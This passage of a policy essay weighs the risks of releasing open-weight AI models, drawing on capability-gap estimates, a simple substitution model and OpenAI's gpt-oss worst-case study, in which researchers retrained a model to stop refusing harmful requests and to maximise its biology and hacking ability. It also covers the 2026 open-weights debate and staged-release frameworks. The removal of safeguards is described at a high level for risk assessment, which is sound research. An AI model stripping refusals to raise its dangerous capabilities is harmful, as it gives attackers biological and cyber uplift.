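The gap runs from the public launch of a closed model to the launch of an open model that does equally well on tests, so it doesn't measure how long people wait for a usable model. The developer may have had the closed model for months before launch, and somebody who downloads the open model may need much longer to make it useful, especially if it needs 64 chips. The institute's figures also provide little information about research ability, and the institute has not published results for each model behind the 2025 range.

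In Commey's model, the rates at which a follower reaches a substitute by separate routes add up, so the model can also show how much the gap depends on earlier releases. In an invented example, a follower might succeed at a rate of 0.8 a year through its own research, 0.6 by distilling hosted models and 0.6 by using other developers' open models and papers. The total is 2, so the average wait is six months. If the follower had no hosted models to distill, the rate would be 1.4 and the average wait about eight and a half months. If it had no open models or papers either, the wait would be 15 months.

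White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Moonshot had not publicly answered the accusations when it published the weights. If the distillation claim is true, Anthropic's decision to sell access to Fable helped narrow the gap between Fable and the best open model.

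The measured gap is more useful to a developer deciding whether to open one model than to a government considering restrictions on all strong open models. Other companies will probably keep releasing models whatever the developer does, so a gap of a few months is a reasonable first guess at how much time its release would save other people. The government would be restricting the releases that keep the gap short, so it should expect a longer delay than the measured gap, though nobody knows how much longer.

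### Small steps that add up

OpenAI faced a version of this problem in 2025, when it was deciding whether to return to open weights with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, all from OpenAI, studied how dangerous an attacker could make the model. They trained the larger version to stop refusing harmful requests and then to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

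The retrained model did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered below its threshold for high risk. On most of the biology tests, some existing open model already scored about as well as the original gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add only a little risk, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead. The researchers hadn't retrained the rival open models the same way, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with those models.

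They did not test whether gpt-oss could speed up AI research, which OpenAI's safety framework covers as "self-improvement". They judged the model to be far from a worrying level and thought a little more training was unlikely to change this.

The paper ends with a warning that comparing each model with those already available isn't enough. A series of open releases could bring open models to a high or critical level of danger even if no single release made a clear jump. Such a series could likewise speed up research even if no single release clearly did.

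Suppose six developers release open models two months apart, and each model scores 2 points higher than the one before. If any one of them held back, the best open model would be 2 points worse for two months, until the next release. That is a loss of 4 point-months, and six such losses add up to 24. If all six held back, the best open model would be 2 points worse for the first two months, 4 points worse for the next two, and so on up to 12, for a total loss of 84 point-months over the year.

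Each developer's release made little difference given the other five, but the six together made three and a half times as much difference as the sum of their separate effects. The example assumes that each developer would have built the same model without the others. If they learn from one another, as DeepSeek and Alibaba did, one missing release would also set back later ones, so the separate effects would be larger and closer to the joint effect.

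The baseline for comparison also rises with each release. If all six developers may open any model at most 2 points better than the best open one, and each releases a model 2 points better than the last, every release passes and the final model is 12 points above the starting level. Environmental reviewers handle similar cases by assessing the combined effect of many projects. For open models, Wallace and colleagues recommended considering the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

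A fixed limit stops the drift only if enough developers adopt it. If one company stops at the limit while five others continue, it delays everyone else by two months, and its competitors get the attention and the customers.

### The 2026 argument over open weights

On 24 July, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights, a large group of American and foreign companies urged the United States to support open models. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and NVIDIA signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but Anthropic did not. The signatories' strongest argument about research is that start-ups and universities can build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They also argue that open models increase competition, and that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

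People who worry about a race could agree with much of this. If open weights increase competition and innovation, they also speed up AI development, which the signatories treat as a benefit and their critics as a danger. The letter acknowledges that developers can't control weights after release but doesn't discuss how fast the technology should advance. Some signatories also have a commercial interest, since chip makers and cloud companies earn money when customers run open models.

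OpenAI's position was mixed. Shortly before the company signed, Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism". He also thought K3 seemed to be a very good model.

Anthropic said it supported open models that lack dangerous capabilities, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The best argument for this position is that nobody can recall released weights, so a developer's last chance to prevent harm comes before release. Alexander found the statement ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. By then, a strict reading would rule out the strongest open models. The rule would bind only the companies that accepted it, and Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish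 a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

Alexander was neutral. He expected that open models would not be sustainable in the long run, but he didn't think a ban was worth the political effort yet. In his view, harm from criminals would start small enough for governments to react in time, and closed models were about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn people and prepare. He admitted that this argument would be weaker if AI improved so quickly that large biological attacks became possible before anyone attempted a small one.

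He was also less worried about openness than when OpenAI was founded. He feared then that anyone with an open model could become a leading laboratory. Now, he wrote, people with the weights "can use it but not improve upon it". This is a fair description of what most people can do with K3, because a group that can rent 64 chips for a few days can't train K3's successor. It is too strong as a general claim, since outsiders quickly improved R1's smaller models.

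Some AI safety researchers accept open models for a different reason. In 2025, one of them estimated that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic. The researcher thought that such releases would probably still do more good than harm, because they would let people outside the companies study and retrain powerful models and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both might lower the chance of a much larger catastrophe in which people lose control of AI. The researcher did not campaign for such releases, because the deaths were likely and the benefits uncertain.

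The researcher expected open release to become harmful once models could make AI research much faster, perhaps by speeding up progress in algorithms 1.5-fold. Releases would also do more harm if they revealed important methods that the leading companies didn't know. K3 could be such a case, because Moonshot claims that its new architecture gets about 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power as the previous Kimi model. A leading laboratory has little use for K3's weights but could copy an architecture that saved it computing power, if it hadn't already found something similar. Free models could also slow AI research by reducing the leading companies' revenue and so their investment in research, though this effect is more speculative.

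Researchers also disagree about how much safety research depends on the largest open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model near the frontier. In response to the 2025 estimate, others in the field said that safety researchers had barely used the full-size R1 and had mostly worked with its small versions and a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba. If so, developers could provide much of the benefit by releasing good small models, even if they kept the largest ones closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper. K3 needs 64 chips, so it is much less useful for safety research, although better software and cheaper rental may change that.

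### Opening a model in stages

Several proposals fall between full release and none. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Casper and colleagues study staged deployment, in which a developer gives partial access first and can change its plans if it sees unexpected uses.

The most detailed version comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the model developer Z.AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones by the risk that remains after safety measures. Developers can publish the weights of a green model, but they should limit or stage the release of a yellow one, for instance by giving vetted researchers access first, and suspend the release of a red one. They should also check periodically whether a series of releases has added up to a larger risk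 than any one of them seemed to pose.

Z.AI followed a similar process with its GLM-5.3 model. Selected security organisations tested it first, then more people got access, including through Z.AI's paid service. The company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

A staged release helps only if the first users can finish something important before others have an equivalent model. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this. If selected defenders finish their work at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, then

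chance = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With his illustrative values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, defenders with a year's head start have a 70 per cent chance of finishing in time. An 11-day head start, as long as the gap between K3's announcement and the release of its weights, would give them a 7 per cent chance. Even an unlimited head start would raise the chance only to 72 per cent, because attackers might find a substitute first. Applied to research, the formula suggests that a few weeks of early access would do little for safety researchers whose projects take months.

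Early access also favours people whom the developer already knows or who have relevant publications, which Meta required for OPT-175B. A university group without them would wait as long as if the developer had withheld the model. In Commey's model, poorly resourced groups face this kind of delay.

The framework is also not designed to limit indirect acceleration. Tse and colleagues focus on misuse and accidents, and they leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. They count faster cumulative progress by researchers with fewer resources as a benefit of openness. Under the framework, a release could therefore be rated safer because it sped up AI research by many other groups, as long as the model was poor at hacking and biology.
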